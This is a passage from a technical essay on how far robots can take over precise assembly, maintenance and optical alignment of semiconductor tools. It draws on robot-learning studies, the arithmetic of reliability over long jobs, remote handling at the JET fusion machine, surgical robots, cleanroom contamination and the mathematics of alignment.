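However, practice helps a great deal. Su and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on nine tasks from chemistry laboratories, such as pushing a pipette into its tip and moving glass cuvettes between racks. With fine-tuning alone, it succeeded in 68% of trials. They then gave their own version an average of 46 minutes of reinforcement learning per task, with a person correcting its mistakes, and it succeeded in 177 of 180 trials (98%). HIL-SERL succeeded in only 3% of trials on these tasks, which are longer than the ones it was designed for and allow objects to start almost anywhere in a large area.

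Even the tightest of these tasks allowed a sideways error of 0.25 mm, equivalent to a clearance of about 0.5 mm, so they were all much easier than fitting a dowel. For fine alignment, the operator made corrections by pressing keys that moved the arm in small fixed steps, because a hand-held controller passed on hand tremor.

Physical Intelligence used a similar approach for assembly in *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026). The large model does most of the task, and a small network learns to adjust its motions at the most delicate moment. The company tested this on driving a 3 mm screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a power cord. The small network made the most precise stages up to three times faster. Training it on the Ethernet cable took 15 minutes of robot data, collected over two hours. The median attempt then took 66 time steps, compared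 with 146 for a person teleoperating the robot and 228 for the large model alone.

A robot can therefore outperform a person controlling a robot, at least with a plug. A technician working by hand would be harder to beat. The company reports successes per ten minutes, which combines speed and reliability, so the results don't show how often an attempt fails.

Newer models need less training for each task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model performs as well as fine-tuned specialists on a range of tasks and can do some that were not in its training data, such as using unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folding laundry with a robot that had no laundry data. These are signs of flexibility, but neither task involves fitting metal parts to hundredths of a millimetre.

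There is less evidence from long runs in real workplaces. One company that packs orders with these models reports on Physical Intelligence's website that success rates and speed have risen with each generation, but it still has a team that steps in remotely when a robot gets stuck. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting customers fine-tune its latest models for their own robots, though its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) still describes deploying robots as "challenging". *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that the developer had no revenue at that point. The lack of revenue reflects its business plan more than its robots, but it also suggests that factories were not yet relying on these models on a large scale.

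### The arithmetic of long jobs

If a job has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing without a failure is pⁿ. The table shows this chance for a job of 200 steps.

| Success per step | Jobs finished |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 98% |

At the 95% success rate that Ma's policy achieved on unfamiliar parts, a robot would complete about one 200-step job in 28,000. To complete 95% of such jobs, it would need to succeed at about 99.97% of steps, or fail once in roughly 3,900. Even 99.99% would not be enough for a whole scanner, because a robot tightening the 40,000 bolts of Intel's scanner in Ireland would still get about four wrong.

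*Play2Perfect* (2026) gives a small example of how failures add up on a real robot. Its policy first learns by playing with objects and then practises assembly. It inserted a part in 10 of 10 trials with 10 mm of clearance and in 9 of 10 with 2 mm. On an assembly with several parts, it succeeded in 16 of 20 trials at one stage and 12 of 16 at another. The second figure appears to count only the runs that passed the first stage. If so, 12 of 20 runs (60%) completed both.

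Retrying makes a large difference. Suppose a robot succeeds at 99% of steps, notices 90% of its failures and retries each of those once, with the same chance of success. The success rate per step becomes:

0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.9989

Over 200 steps, this success rate means the robot finishes 80% of jobs, up from 13%. Almost all the remaining failures are ones the robot didn't notice, so unlimited retries would raise the figure only to about 82%. Noticing 99% of failures and retrying once would raise it to 96%. When a robot is already fairly good at each step, checking its work better helps more than making more attempts.

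These figures assume that failures are independent, but often they are not. A knocked camera or a worn gripper affects every step until someone fixes it. Suppose nine jobs in ten run at 99.9% success per step, and in the tenth a knocked camera cuts that to about 91%. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but 74% of jobs finish, compared with 13% if failures were independent, because most failures fall in the same few jobs.

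Retries also help less when failures share a cause. If the pin is too big for the hole, the second attempt will fail too, and it may scratch the hole. Errors can carry over between steps. A slightly crooked bracket may go unnoticed and then make the next ten bolts hard to fit. The steps in a real job also vary in difficulty. If 199 steps never fail and one succeeds half the time, half the jobs fail, even though the average success rate per step is 99.75%.

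### Noticing, diagnosing and preventing faults

To recover well from an error, a robot needs to notice that something has gone wrong, work out why, and avoid doing damage in the meantime. It can be good at one of these and bad at the others.

A jam is often easy to detect because the part stops before it reaches the expected depth. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) shows a robot that jammed a part one second into the insertion, pulled it partly out, tried again, and seated it within nine seconds of the part first entering the hole. The robot learned this manoeuvre, which no engineer had programmed, in about half an hour of practice with human help. Its success rate rose to at least 95% during that practice, compared with 62% from imitation alone.

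A robot can also predict failure, as the wrench robot does. Liu and colleagues trained its forecasting network on 10,000 simulated attempts to estimate the chance that the current attempt will succeed within a certain time. A simpler version uses only the elapsed time and triggers a retry when the estimated chance of success falls below 20%. Stopping early saves time and may avoid some harmful contact.

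Other failures leave no immediate sign. A seal with a fibre across it looks and feels much like a good one, and the leak test that reveals the fault may come days later, after the robot has built other parts on top of the seal. People also did some of the checking in the experiments above. In Meng's training, a person judged whether each insertion had succeeded, and in the common test, a person reported the status of each task to Ma's system. Ma and colleagues list automatic assessment and recovery as future work.

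Diagnosis is harder, because different faults can produce the same symptom. A pin that stops after 4 mm may be tilted or the wrong pin, or there may be a burr or a speck of metal in the hole. A tilted pin needs another attempt at a different angle, but pushing again on a speck of metal could ruin the surface. Liu's robot did not need to tell faults apart, because lifting the wrench and starting again dealt with all three causes of failure the researchers found: the wrench stuck through friction, the nut turned, or the wrench started from an unfamiliar position. Many faults in a chipmaking machine do not share a single remedy like this.

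Current AI models should be most useful for diagnosing faults. Large models that work with text and images can read a service manual, the machine's logs and photographs of the part, then list possible causes and suggest a measurement to distinguish them. If a module fails its leak test, for example, a model could compare the tightening records of all the bolts and propose where to spray helium first. Technicians do much the same, but a model can search far more records. A person or robot still has to collect the physical evidence, for example by removing a pin and shining a light into its hole. A model also cannot distinguish two causes from sensor data if both produce the same readings.

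AI models can also help a robot follow a long procedure. They can turn written instructions into a list of actions, look up the torque for each bolt and block the next step until a check has passed. They are also getting better at tracking progress. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence added a memory to its models that allows tasks longer than ten minutes. A job of 200 steps would take about an hour and a half at 28 seconds per step, the average length of Su's tasks, but an ordinary program could record which steps had been completed. Determining whether each step succeeded is much harder.

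A success rate doesn't show how much force a robot used, and too much force can damage parts. At 0.05 mm of clearance, Meng's policy without touch succeeded about half the time, but with jolts of more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg object. With touch, the jolts stayed within 20 newtons, and the largest twisting force fell from 160 to 90 newton-millimetres. The reward for both policies depended only on whether the peg went in, so an insertion that scratched the hole could still earn full reward. A toolmaker would have to measure the force and inspect the surfaces, and would probably want to penalize hard contact during training.

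### Would a tuned industrial cell do better?

Operators of automated production lines might object that these success rates are far too pessimistic, because researchers deliberately vary the starting position, train for an hour or less, and usually count only the first attempt. In a factory robot cell, fixtures hold every part in the same place, chamfers guide the pins, and a compliant wrist absorbs the remaining error. Engineers then spend weeks removing each cause of failure, because nobody would run a production line that dropped one part in twenty.

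The objection is largely right. Wafer-handling robots show how reliable a machine can become when its task never changes. Laboratory comparisons can also make conventional methods look worse than they are. Ma and colleagues tested four conventional methods in simulation, including the spiral search, across four clearances. These succeeded in 20% to 29% of trials, compared with 92% for the learned policy with force feedback. But the researchers had added random errors to the hole's position and the sensor readings, and a good cell would remove most of those errors. The comparison shows that learned policies cope better with variation, but not that they would beat a well-tuned cell.

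Tuning takes many repetitions, though, and toolmakers get fewer than most manufacturers. To be 95% confident that a step succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, an engineer needs about 3,000 successes in a row. At ASML's 2025 rate of 535 systems a year, that would take more than five years of production, even if every model included the same step once.

A toolmaker could use a practice rig instead. At 30 seconds per attempt, 3,000 attempts take 25 hours. Practicing 200 different steps this way would take 5,000 hours, or about seven months of continuous running, and more if any step failed. A large toolmaker could manage that if the rig behaved like the real module, but it would have to repeat part of the practice after each design change. Policies that are trained in simulation and carry over to new parts should reduce this work, although the toolmaker would still have to check the result on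 real parts.

Robots have better prospects with steps that recur many times within one machine. A scanner with 3,000 cables has up to 6,000 cable ends to connect, and one with 40,000 bolts requires more repetitions of a single basic skill than most laboratory studies have run. The bolts differ in size and many are hard to reach, but a toolmaker could tune a robot for the most common sizes in the most accessible places and leave the rest to technicians.

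## Hands, touch, reach and cleanliness: limits of the robot's body

Training cannot help a robot whose arm doesn't reach the bolt or whose joints shed particles onto a mirror. An engineer can separate limits of the body from limits of control by having a person teleoperate the robot through the task. The body may be the problem if the person fails, but if the person succeeds, the arm, hand and sensors are good enough and the robot only lacks software that can replace the person.

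When a person controls a robot arm, failure at a task is harder to interpret than success, because a poor camera view or a delay in the controls may be to blame. Software can also sometimes do better than a person with the same arm, as Physical Intelligence found in its test with an Ethernet cable. Success is limited evidence too, because it often depends on special tools and on parts designed for the robot, and it doesn't show whether the arm is fast, clean and durable enough for a fab. The person also has a lifetime's experience of how objects behave, which software may lack even if it receives the same camera images and force data.

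### Thirty years of remote handling at JET

The Joint European Torus (JET), an experimental fusion machine in England, provides some of the best evidence. Its ring-shaped vacuum vessel held a plasma far hotter than any etcher's. Experiments in 1997 left the vessel so radioactive that a worker inside would have reached JET's annual dose limit within two hours. *Teleoperation in use at the Joint European Torus* (Rolfe, 1999) describes how, in 1998, operators replaced the divertor, a ring of tiled modules at the bottom of the vessel, entirely by teleoperation.

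The team used MASCOT, a two-armed robot on the end of a 10-metre jointed boom. The operator moves a matching pair of arms in a control room and feels contact forces through them, down to about 1 newton, the weight of 100 grams. Each of MASCOT's arms can lift 20 kg. The team released 480 bolts, took out 144 modules and installed 192 new ones. The gaps between tiles were nominally 4 mm but could shrink to 1.4 mm, and the tile edges were sharp and easily damaged. To keep neighbouring modules from colliding, special handling tools locked into each other and guided each module into place.

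The job finished on time after 15 weeks. At 16 hours a day, six days a week, that is about 1,440 hours inside the vessel, or roughly three hours for each of the about 450 components handled. Rolfe also compared remote work with the same work done by hand.

| Task at JET | Remote | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Inner-wall tiles handled | 2.1 an hour | 5 an hour |
| Small electrical sockets replaced | 4 an hour | 8 an hour (estimate) |
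| Inspection of the whole vessel | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| 3D survey of the divertor | 32 hours | 20 hours (estimate) |

Remote work took about 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as manual work. The gap for tiles and sockets was wider in practice, because the manual rates are for one team and JET usually sent in two teams.

Ten more tasks came up after the work began, and the operators completed them all. One was to clean dust and flakes off two quartz windows 1.75 metres below the divertor, reachable only through a 12 by 35 mm slot. Engineers made a nozzle 2.5 metres long and 11 mm wide, and the operators vacuumed the windows in a single shift, which took nine days to prepare for. Two new modules didn't fit because they clashed with sheet metal that people had shaped by hand years earlier. The operators removed the modules, and workers outside the vessel cut them to fit.

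In 1995, JET's engineers began a programme to make the equipment more reliable. They also wrote 390 detailed procedures and made over 100 tools. Operators rehearsed in a full-size copy of the vessel. Each shift needed four people, and JET trained three such teams. Planners added 20% to the schedule, partly because operators' eyes and hands tired (Cusack, Brown and colleagues, 1998, *Operational Experience from the JET Remote Handling Tile Exchange*). The best operators were the workshop technicians who maintained the robots.

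A larger job, replacing JET's inner wall with 2,880 separately installed items, went less smoothly. It required 280 new pieces of tooling and was completed in May 2011. *JET ITER-Like Wall* (Matthews, Beurskens and colleagues, 2011) reports that the work took four months longer than the planned 12, mainly because the real wall differed from the computer model in several hundred places. The robot and its tools fell short most clearly on tasks that were not feasible remotely, for which people had to enter the vessel briefly three times.

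The wall also had to be precise, with exposed steps of no more than 0.04 mm between tiles in the hottest areas. The booms' pre-programmed moves were accurate only to about a centimetre, so the precision had to come from the parts, which the team had already assembled and measured on jigs. MASCOT then carried a laser scanner around the vessel to check the result.

Boessenkool, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Where to improve in human-in-the-loop tele-operated maintenance?*, timed 50 of these installations from video. The operator had to place a unit of about 10 kg, then run in and tighten two dowels and two bolts. When nothing went wrong, the two most experienced operators took a median of about 164 seconds, and a third operator, with two months' experience, took 240. Reaching expert level can take two years. Jams, corrections and other departures from the procedure took up 30% of the total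 time. The longest interruption lasted 28 minutes, although it needed only a small adjustment to fix. The four longest interruptions happened while a trainee was operating.

Much of this resembles work on an etcher, where technicians also replace worn parts that face a plasma inside a vacuum vessel. By the teleoperation test, robot bodies have been good enough to handle many bolts, plugs and tiles since 1998. But the economics are very different. JET used robots because people could not safely enter, and stopping the machine cost hundreds of thousands of pounds a day. In *Remote Handling at JET*, Owen and Skilton (2017) report that the control room usually had a crew of six and that each type of tile had its own special tool. A fab would be unlikely to use six people and a robot to replace an edge ring that one technician can replace by hand.

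JET has closed, but MASCOT is still in use. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) plans to use it to remove about 3,000 tiles and components over four years from April 2026, according to UKAEA's *JET Decommissioning and Repurposing*. Upgrading the remote handling system took more than 400,000 hours of work, including training (UKAEA), or about 235 person-years at 1,700 hours a year.

### Surgical robots with and without a surgeon

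Surgical robots pass the teleoperation test on a far larger scale. Surgeons performed more than 2.5 million operations in 2024 with Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci system. The surgeon sits at a console and controls thin, jointed-tip instruments inserted through small cuts in the patient. The system scales down the surgeon's movements and filters out tremor. For more than 20 years it gave surgeons almost no sense of force, so they judged how hard they were pulling by watching the tissue stretch. They could still sew with fine thread in a space the size of a fist.

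Surgery resembles work inside a crowded module because both involve narrow access, delicate surfaces and flexible material. But surgery requires much less force than tightening a large bolt, and tissue stretches to absorb small errors in position. A surgical robot also needs a team around it, including a bedside assistant who changes its instruments.

Researchers have begun to replace the surgeon with software that controls the same kind of robot. In 2025, a team at Johns Hopkins University trained software on recordings of people operating da Vinci arms. The software then clipped and cut the duct and artery of gallbladders taken from dead pigs, a 17-step procedure. It completed all eight trials without help, correcting several of its own mistakes in each, but was slower than a surgeon.

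This is strong evidence that control was the missing part, at least for this task. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because eight trials are too few to establish a high success rate. The organs also did not bleed or move with breathing, but that matters less for work on chipmaking machines than for surgery on patients.

### What fingertips sense and how long hands last

*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Rodney Brooks, 2025) cites studies showing that the hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes in pressure. One type detects the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before the object falls. Muscles and tendons also contain sensors for stretch and force.

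Brooks describes an experiment by Roland Johansson, a Swedish physiologist, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long to light it, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand. A toolmaker could often accept a robot that takes four times as long, but not one that drops a screw into an open module.

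Artificial fingertips already record fine spatial detail, but they are much worse at capturing fast changes. Ruan and colleagues used camera-based sensors that produce images of 480 by 640 pixels, or about 307,000 points for each fingertip. They recorded data 30 times a second, which cannot capture vibrations above 15 cycles a second, whereas human skin responds to vibrations of several hundred. A force sensor in the wrist can be fast enough, but it measures only three forces and three torques, so it cannot directly locate the contact on the finger. A hand could combine both kinds of sensor, but it would need more wiring and have more parts to wear out.

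Robot hands also have far fewer joints than human hands. Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung's chip factory in Austin, Texas, told a conference that fitting an O-ring (a rubber sealing ring) or driving a screw was still a significant challenge for robot hands. He counted 23 independent movements in the human hand and argued that robot hands needed more than they had (Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*). MASCOT's record suggests that he overstates the need, at least for bolts. MASCOT turned hundreds of bolts with simple grippers because each gripper held a tool made for the job. The bolts also stayed attached to their modules, so the operators never had to pick up a loose one.

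More joints would create a problem with wear. According to Brooks, nobody has yet built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial use, and most factory robots still use two parallel jaws or suction cups. Small mechanisms can wear out quickly. Thin cables move the tips of da Vinci surgical instruments, and Intuitive limits many of these instruments to 10 to 18 operations. If a robot hand made ten finger movements per bolt, the 40,000 bolts of Intel's scanner in Ireland would require 400,000 movements. It is easier to build a simple gripper with interchangeable tools that lasts that long, though changing tools takes time.

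### Brooks's argument against learning from video

Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has built humanoid robots since the 1990s. His essay is aimed at companies such as Tesla and Figure, which planned to train humanoids mainly on videos of people using their hands. Supporters of this approach point out that neural networks learned to recognize speech, label images and write text from large amounts of data rather than from rules written by engineers.

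Brooks replies that engineers had prepared the data carefully for speech, image and language systems. Speech systems usually receive sound already split into frequency bands, and image networks have a structure that recognizes the same pattern anywhere in a picture. Language models receive text already divided into common fragments of words. Engineers could also draw on a long tradition of recording sound, pictures and writing for other people to hear, see or read, but no such tradition exists for touch. Video leaves out the forces on the hand, so Brooks concludes that a robot trained on video alone will not become dexterous. He also suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas most robot policies map the current sensor readings directly to the next movement.

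The essay quotes criticisms by Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks. Holson estimated that robots trained on demonstrations were precise to only 1 to 3 cm, with no force feedback at the wrist and little control of individual fingers. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* he set 15 household challenges that he thought would expose these weaknesses. In one of the hardest, someone drops a ring of keys into the robot's hand, and the robot must pick the right key and turn it in a lock without putting the keys down.

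Holson expected the challenges to take years. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robot completed 11 of the 15, including spreading peanut butter and washing windows, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Holson had thought such tasks needed force feedback, but he acknowledged that the company "didn't need fancy sensing or actuation" (*Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*). The result fits the view of Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg, two of the company's researchers, that a lack of intelligence has held robots back more than hardware has (Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*).

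These results refute Holson's forecast and weaken Brooks's broader claim that dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch. They don't directly test his claim about video, because the company's models also learn from robots that people teleoperate. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its models made better use of human video as they grew. This counts against Brooks, but the video again supplemented robot data. Figure has added touch sensors and palm cameras to its robots. Its newer system carried out 61 actions in a row during a four-minute household task.

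Brooks has a stronger case on precise assembly. In the peg experiments, policies with touch or force feedback beat those without it at every clearance of 0.25 mm or less. The gripper and the peg hide the contact from the cameras, so vision guides the last small corrections poorly. Networks trained on ordinary photographs also tend to miss fine deformations, so Ruan and colleagues built a separate network for touch and trained it to reconstruct the touch images. This supports Brooks's view that touch needs its own methods, but also shows that researchers are already developing them.

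Forecasts for humanoid robots differ widely. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, said that capable humanoids were "a few-years-away problem", while Brooks expects to wait more than ten years for a profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity (Scientific American). Toolmakers don't need to wait for humanoids, because an arm mounted on a rail can do most of the same handwork.

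### Cables, hoses and seals

Six numbers describe the position and angle of a rigid part, but a flexible part needs many more. A computer model that divides a metre of hose into 50 short segments, each able to bend in two directions and twist, needs 150 numbers for the shape alone. Cameras capture only part of the hose, and the rest may be behind a bracket. How the hose's shape changes also depends on friction and on how it was coiled in the box, so two hoses of the same type can respond differently to the same push.

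O-rings cause a different problem because they stretch. Suppose a robot presses a ring into a circular groove 400 mm across, starting at one point and working its way round. The groove is about 1,257 mm long, so if the robot stretches the ring by 1% as it goes, about 13 mm will be left over at the end and bulge out of the groove. Technicians avoid this by pressing the ring in at several opposite points first and then working in the sections between them. They also feel for twists, which can cause a leak even if the ring looks flat. Metal foil seals tolerate even less mishandling, because a crease in the foil is permanent and the technician has to start again with a new seal.

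Robots have become better at handling flexible objects. One of the tasks that Physical Intelligence's robot completed in 2025 involved a dog-waste bag, a thin film that clings to itself, and the company's robots have since handled zip ties, cables and laundry. Most of these tasks tolerate large errors, such as a towel folded a centimetre out of line, but an O-ring a few millimetres out of its groove ruins the seal. Plugging in a cable is easier than routing it, because once the robot has hold of the plug, it is handling a rigid object.

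At JET, people routed flexible parts by teleoperation. While replacing the wall, they installed six bundles of cable and 15 conduits for measuring instruments, which extended around half the machine. Matthews and colleagues call this a major challenge. The installation suggests that a robot body can handle long cables when engineers design the bundles and tools for it. Loose hoses behind a scanner's panels would be harder, and none of these results shows a robot routing them on its own.

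### Cramped spaces and heavy modules

An arm that has to reach into a narrow space needs to be thin, but thin arms bend. The tip of a straight rod, held at one end and loaded at the other, sinks by:

δ = FL³/(3EI)

F is the load, L the length and E the stiffness of the material. I depends on the cross-section and equals πd⁴/64 for a solid round rod of diameter d. A steel rod half a metre long and 20 mm thick sags by about 0.5 mm under 20 newtons, the weight of a 2 kg part. A 10 mm rod sags by 8.5 mm. Doubling the length multiplies the sag by eight. A real arm sags more because its joints also flex.

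Technicians' arms bend too, but a technician can brace a wrist against a frame and work by feel behind an obstacle. A robot can do the same only if its surface can safely bear the load and its controller can handle contact along the arm. Surgical instruments have less of this problem because they carry almost no weight. JET's booms can snake around the ring-shaped vessel, but they need many joints and about 1,000 wires each. During the 1998 work, a broken wire left a camera arm stuck where it blocked the boom's exit, and the operators used MASCOT to push the arm back.

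Lifting heavy parts is easier to solve with a bigger machine. ITER, a much larger fusion project under construction in southern France, is testing tools on an industrial robot that can lift 2.3 tonnes. Some of the shielding blocks weigh up to 4 tonnes, so the project is also designing a transporter that weighs 36 tonnes (ITER's *Robots, tools and teams playing in unison*). Another robot, for large port plugs, has to move up to 48 tonnes with millimetre accuracy, according to Fusion for Energy's *Europe’s first remote handling tool is in ITER*. Most fabs have neither the floor space nor a reason to move anything so heavy, but the transporter weighs nine times as much as its load, which gives an idea of how heavy a robot with a long reach has to be.

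ITER's engineers deal with bending by measuring it. Cameras locate parts using markers etched into the steel, to within about 0.06 mm in tests, and force sensors detect contact. The sensors also help when the arm releases a heavy load. A long arm springs up if it lets go suddenly, so the controller gradually removes the tension first (ITER). A toolmaker could use the same methods with a module of a few hundred kilograms, or hang the module from a hoist and use the robot only to guide it into its final position.

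Most of this equipment has not yet worked inside the real vessel. ITER expects to install nearly 20,000 components over two years, working around the clock six days a week, and is building full-size copies of a third of the vessel for practice. Although ITER has to develop robots for later maintenance, people on lifting platforms will still do some of the installation by hand, which is possible because the vessel will not yet be radioactive.

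### Robots as a source of contamination

In a cleanroom, a robot can contaminate the machine it works on, whereas at JET the main danger was to people. The robot sheds particles as its bearings and gears wear and its cables rub against each other. Cleanroom arms have sealed joints and smooth coatings that are easy to wipe, and some draw air inwards to keep particles inside the housing. ABB certifies its cleanroom robots to ISO 14644-1, but how clean a certified robot is depends on its class. The Danish company Universal Robots rates its e-Series arms at class 5, which allows 10,000 times as many particles as the class 1 of ASML's cleanest rooms. Other manufacturers sell cleaner arms, usually at a higher price.

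People shed many particles too. According to measurements from the 1960s that the cleanroom industry still quotes, a person walking in ordinary clothing sheds at least 5 million particles of 0.3 micrometres or larger per minute. Suppose a cleanroom suit holds back 98% of them, so that 100,000 escape each minute. If clean air flows down at 0.45 metres a second through one square metre around the technician, 27 cubic metres pass each minute, carrying about 3,700 particles per cubic metre. Class 5 allows about 10,200 particles of this size per cubic metre, and class 1 allows about one.

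In this example, an arm that only just meets class 5 could shed more than twice as many particles as the technician. Replacing people with robots therefore doesn't automatically make a room cleaner, although a good cleanroom arm should shed fewer particles than the class allows, and it has no skin, hair or breath. The position of the source also matters a great deal, because both rooms and machines rely on clean air to carry particles away from critical surfaces. A clean arm directly above an open module can do more harm than a dirtier one downstream.

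Particle classes don't cover vapours. Grease, plastic cable jackets and rubber seals slowly release molecules (**outgassing**) that can settle on nearby surfaces. In an EUV scanner, the light breaks down hydrocarbons on the mirrors and leaves a carbon film that absorbs light. The soft skin of a touch-sensing fingertip is often silicone, which toolmakers keep away from optics for the same reason. An arm may therefore need special grease and different fingertips from those that worked in the laboratory. A glove would contain some of the contamination but dull the hand's sense of touch.

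Static electricity is a smaller problem with known remedies. Plastic covers and moving cables build up charge, which attracts particles and can damage electronics when it discharges. Technicians wear conductive shoes and wrist straps. A robot's metal frame is easy to earth, but the film of grease in a bearing can insulate one joint from the next, so engineers add a separate conducting path. They also use slightly conductive gripper pads and blow ionized air over parts that cannot be earthed.

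## Aligning optics: measuring the error and moving the part

Optical alignment involves smaller movements than any other work on a chipmaking machine, yet much of it is easier to automate than routing a hose. A technician adjusting a mirror has to watch an instrument to see the effect, and a computer can read the same instrument and move the mirror with a motor. Factories have aligned camera lenses this way for more than a decade. The work around the adjustment, such as fitting spacers under a mirror or finding out why an error won't go away, is harder to automate.

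### The five steps of an alignment

Alignment begins with **coarse placement**, which brings the part close enough for an instrument to detect a useful signal. At the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, a laser tracker locates the 8.4-metre telescope's secondary mirror and camera to within about 40 micrometres and 2 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), according to *Laser-based metrology systems vs wavefront sensing techniques* (Rosignoli, Rodeghiero and colleagues, 2026). In a factory, a gripper or a kinematic mount can often get a small part close enough. A person or a robot has to do this step whenever the part is not already in the machine.

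In the second step, an interferometer, camera or light meter measures how far the light is from its target. Someone may have to install the instrument and remove it afterwards, but the measurement itself takes no handwork. Software then computes the correction.

A hand is a disadvantage for **fine motion**. A typical fine-adjustment screw advances 0.25 mm per turn, so turning it by one degree moves its tip about 0.7 micrometres. Piezoelectric actuators, which contain crystals that expand slightly under a voltage, can move a part by a few nanometres. If a mount has no motors, a person or machine must still turn its screws.

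Finally, glue or a clamp locks the part in position. A machine can apply the glue and switch on the lamp that hardens it, but the part may move in the process. A layer of glue 50 micrometres thick that shrinks by 2% can pull the part 1 micrometre out of place. Some optics avoid this problem because their actuators stay in the machine and keep correcting the position.

*A Photonic Integrated Light Generation, Control, and Delivery Engine* shows most of these steps on a laboratory scale. In this 2026 paper, an electric gripper picks up a tiny laser, a six-axis stage brings it close to a light channel on a chip, and piezoelectric actuators finish the alignment. The researchers ran the laser in short pulses during alignment to keep it from heating up. The joint lost 4.4 decibels, so about 36% of the light got through.

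### Calculating the correction

Suppose a mirror has two actuators, and an instrument measures two components of the wavefront error. The **sensitivity matrix** A gives the change in each component when each actuator moves by one micrometre. Engineers can calculate A from the optical design or measure it by moving one actuator at a time.

If the error is w and the actuators move by x, the new error is w + Ax. The moves that bring it as close as possible to zero are:

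x = −A⁺w

A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. If A has an inverse, A⁺ is that inverse. If there are more measurements than actuators, the actuators may not be able to cancel every component of the error, and A⁺ gives the moves that leave the smallest sum of squared errors.

For example, let A = [[2, 1], [1, 3]] nanometres per micrometre and w = (5, 5) nanometres. The inverse of A is (1/5) × [[3, −1], [−1, 2]], so:

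x = −(1/5) × (3×5 − 1×5, −1×5 + 2×5) = (−2, −1) micrometres

The first component becomes 5 − 2×2 − 1×1 = 0, and the second becomes 5 − 1×2 − 3×1 = 0.

In practice, the matrix is never exactly right. Suppose the 2 should be 2.2 and the 3 should be 2.7. The software keeps using the original matrix, but it measures again after every move.

| Round | Moves (micrometres) | Remaining error (nanometres) | Size of error |
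|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (5, 5) | 7.07 |
| 1 | (−2, −1) | (−0.4, 0.3) | 0.50 |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.2) | (0.06, 0.06) | 0.08 |
| 3 | (−0.024, −0.012) | (−0.005, 0.004) | 0.006 |

Three rounds cut the error by a factor of more than 1,000, even though two entries in the matrix were 10% off. But repetition doesn't fix every mistake. If someone had wired the second actuator backwards, the error would be (2, 6) after the first round, (4, 12) after the second and (8, 24) after the third. Software can catch this by checking that each move has roughly the expected effect.

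Noise is a bigger problem when two actuators have almost the same effect. With A = [[2, 2], [1, 1.01]], a measurement error of 0.1 nanometres in the second component would move each actuator 10 micrometres, in opposite directions. With the original matrix, the same error would move neither actuator by more than 0.04 micrometres.

The Rubin telescope has this problem on a much larger scale. *The Active Optics System on the Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (Megias Homar, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) describes how the telescope's software estimates 50 adjustments from 76 measurements. Ten adjustments shift or tilt the secondary mirror and the camera, and 40 bend the mirrors. The combination of adjustments with the strongest effect on the light has about 840,000 times the effect of the weakest, partly because the matrix relating adjustments to measurements mixes different units. The researchers rescaled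 the matrix to reflect each adjustment's range and its effect on the image, then left out combinations whose effects were lost in the noise. In simulations, the telescope reached its best image quality without large, useless movements.

### Where alignment is already automatic

The lens in a camera module must be in focus across the whole sensor. In one common design, the lens barrel sits in a bead of adhesive with a gap around it, so a machine can shift and tilt it before the adhesive hardens. Vision Systems Design's *Adaptive software improves Kasalis test and alignment system algorithms* (2013) describes a machine that applies the adhesive, aligns the module, hardens the adhesive with ultraviolet light and tests the result, all within 15 seconds. Trioptics, a German maker of optical test equipment, advertised accuracies better than one micrometre and one arcminute (60 arcseconds) in *High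 Volume Camera Module Assembly* (2016). The equipment maker ASMPT says its newer machine for car cameras, which went on the market in 2023, aligns a camera in ten seconds or less. These figures come from the manufacturers and probably describe favourable cases.

Machines that connect optical fibres to chips can be faster still. The German company Physik Instrumente (PI) says its equipment aligns a whole array of fibres in about a second, a hundred times faster than conventional methods, according to CMM Magazine's *Higher throughput in photonic chip manufacturing*. But automation hasn't made the whole process cheap. *Graded Index Couplers for Next Generation Chip-to-Chip and Fiber-to-Chip Photonic Packaging* (2025) puts packaging, assembly and testing at 70–80% of the cost of making silicon photonic chips, and attributes part of the cost to active alignment and bonding.

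The James Webb Space Telescope is a clear example of remote alignment, because nobody could touch its mirrors after launch. Its primary and secondary mirrors have 132 adjustments between them, according to *James Webb Space Telescope Optical Simulation Testbed V* (2018). The original plan in *The James Webb Space Telescope* allowed wavefront errors of up to 200 micrometres during the coarse stage. Engineers on the ground used the telescope's images to calculate the mirror commands. *The Science Performance of JWST as Characterized in Commissioning* (2022) reports that they aligned the mirrors to within about 10 nanometres, the resolution of the sensing and control system. The requirement for the telescope's total wavefront error was 131 nanometres.

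Webb shows that optics can be aligned without human hands, but people had to prepare extensively. Engineers rehearsed the procedure on a model with 18 mirror segments and tried it on the Keck Telescope in Hawaii, according to *Genesis of the James Webb Space Telescope Architecture* (2025).

The ground-based Rubin telescope corrects its optics between exposures, moving to a new position about every 30 seconds. Rosignoli and colleagues found no significant decline in its image quality over time after an alignment. They also studied the Large Binocular Telescope in Arizona, where lasers now track the distance between each main mirror and its camera. Operators now realign the optics with star images every one and a half to two hours, instead of every half hour.

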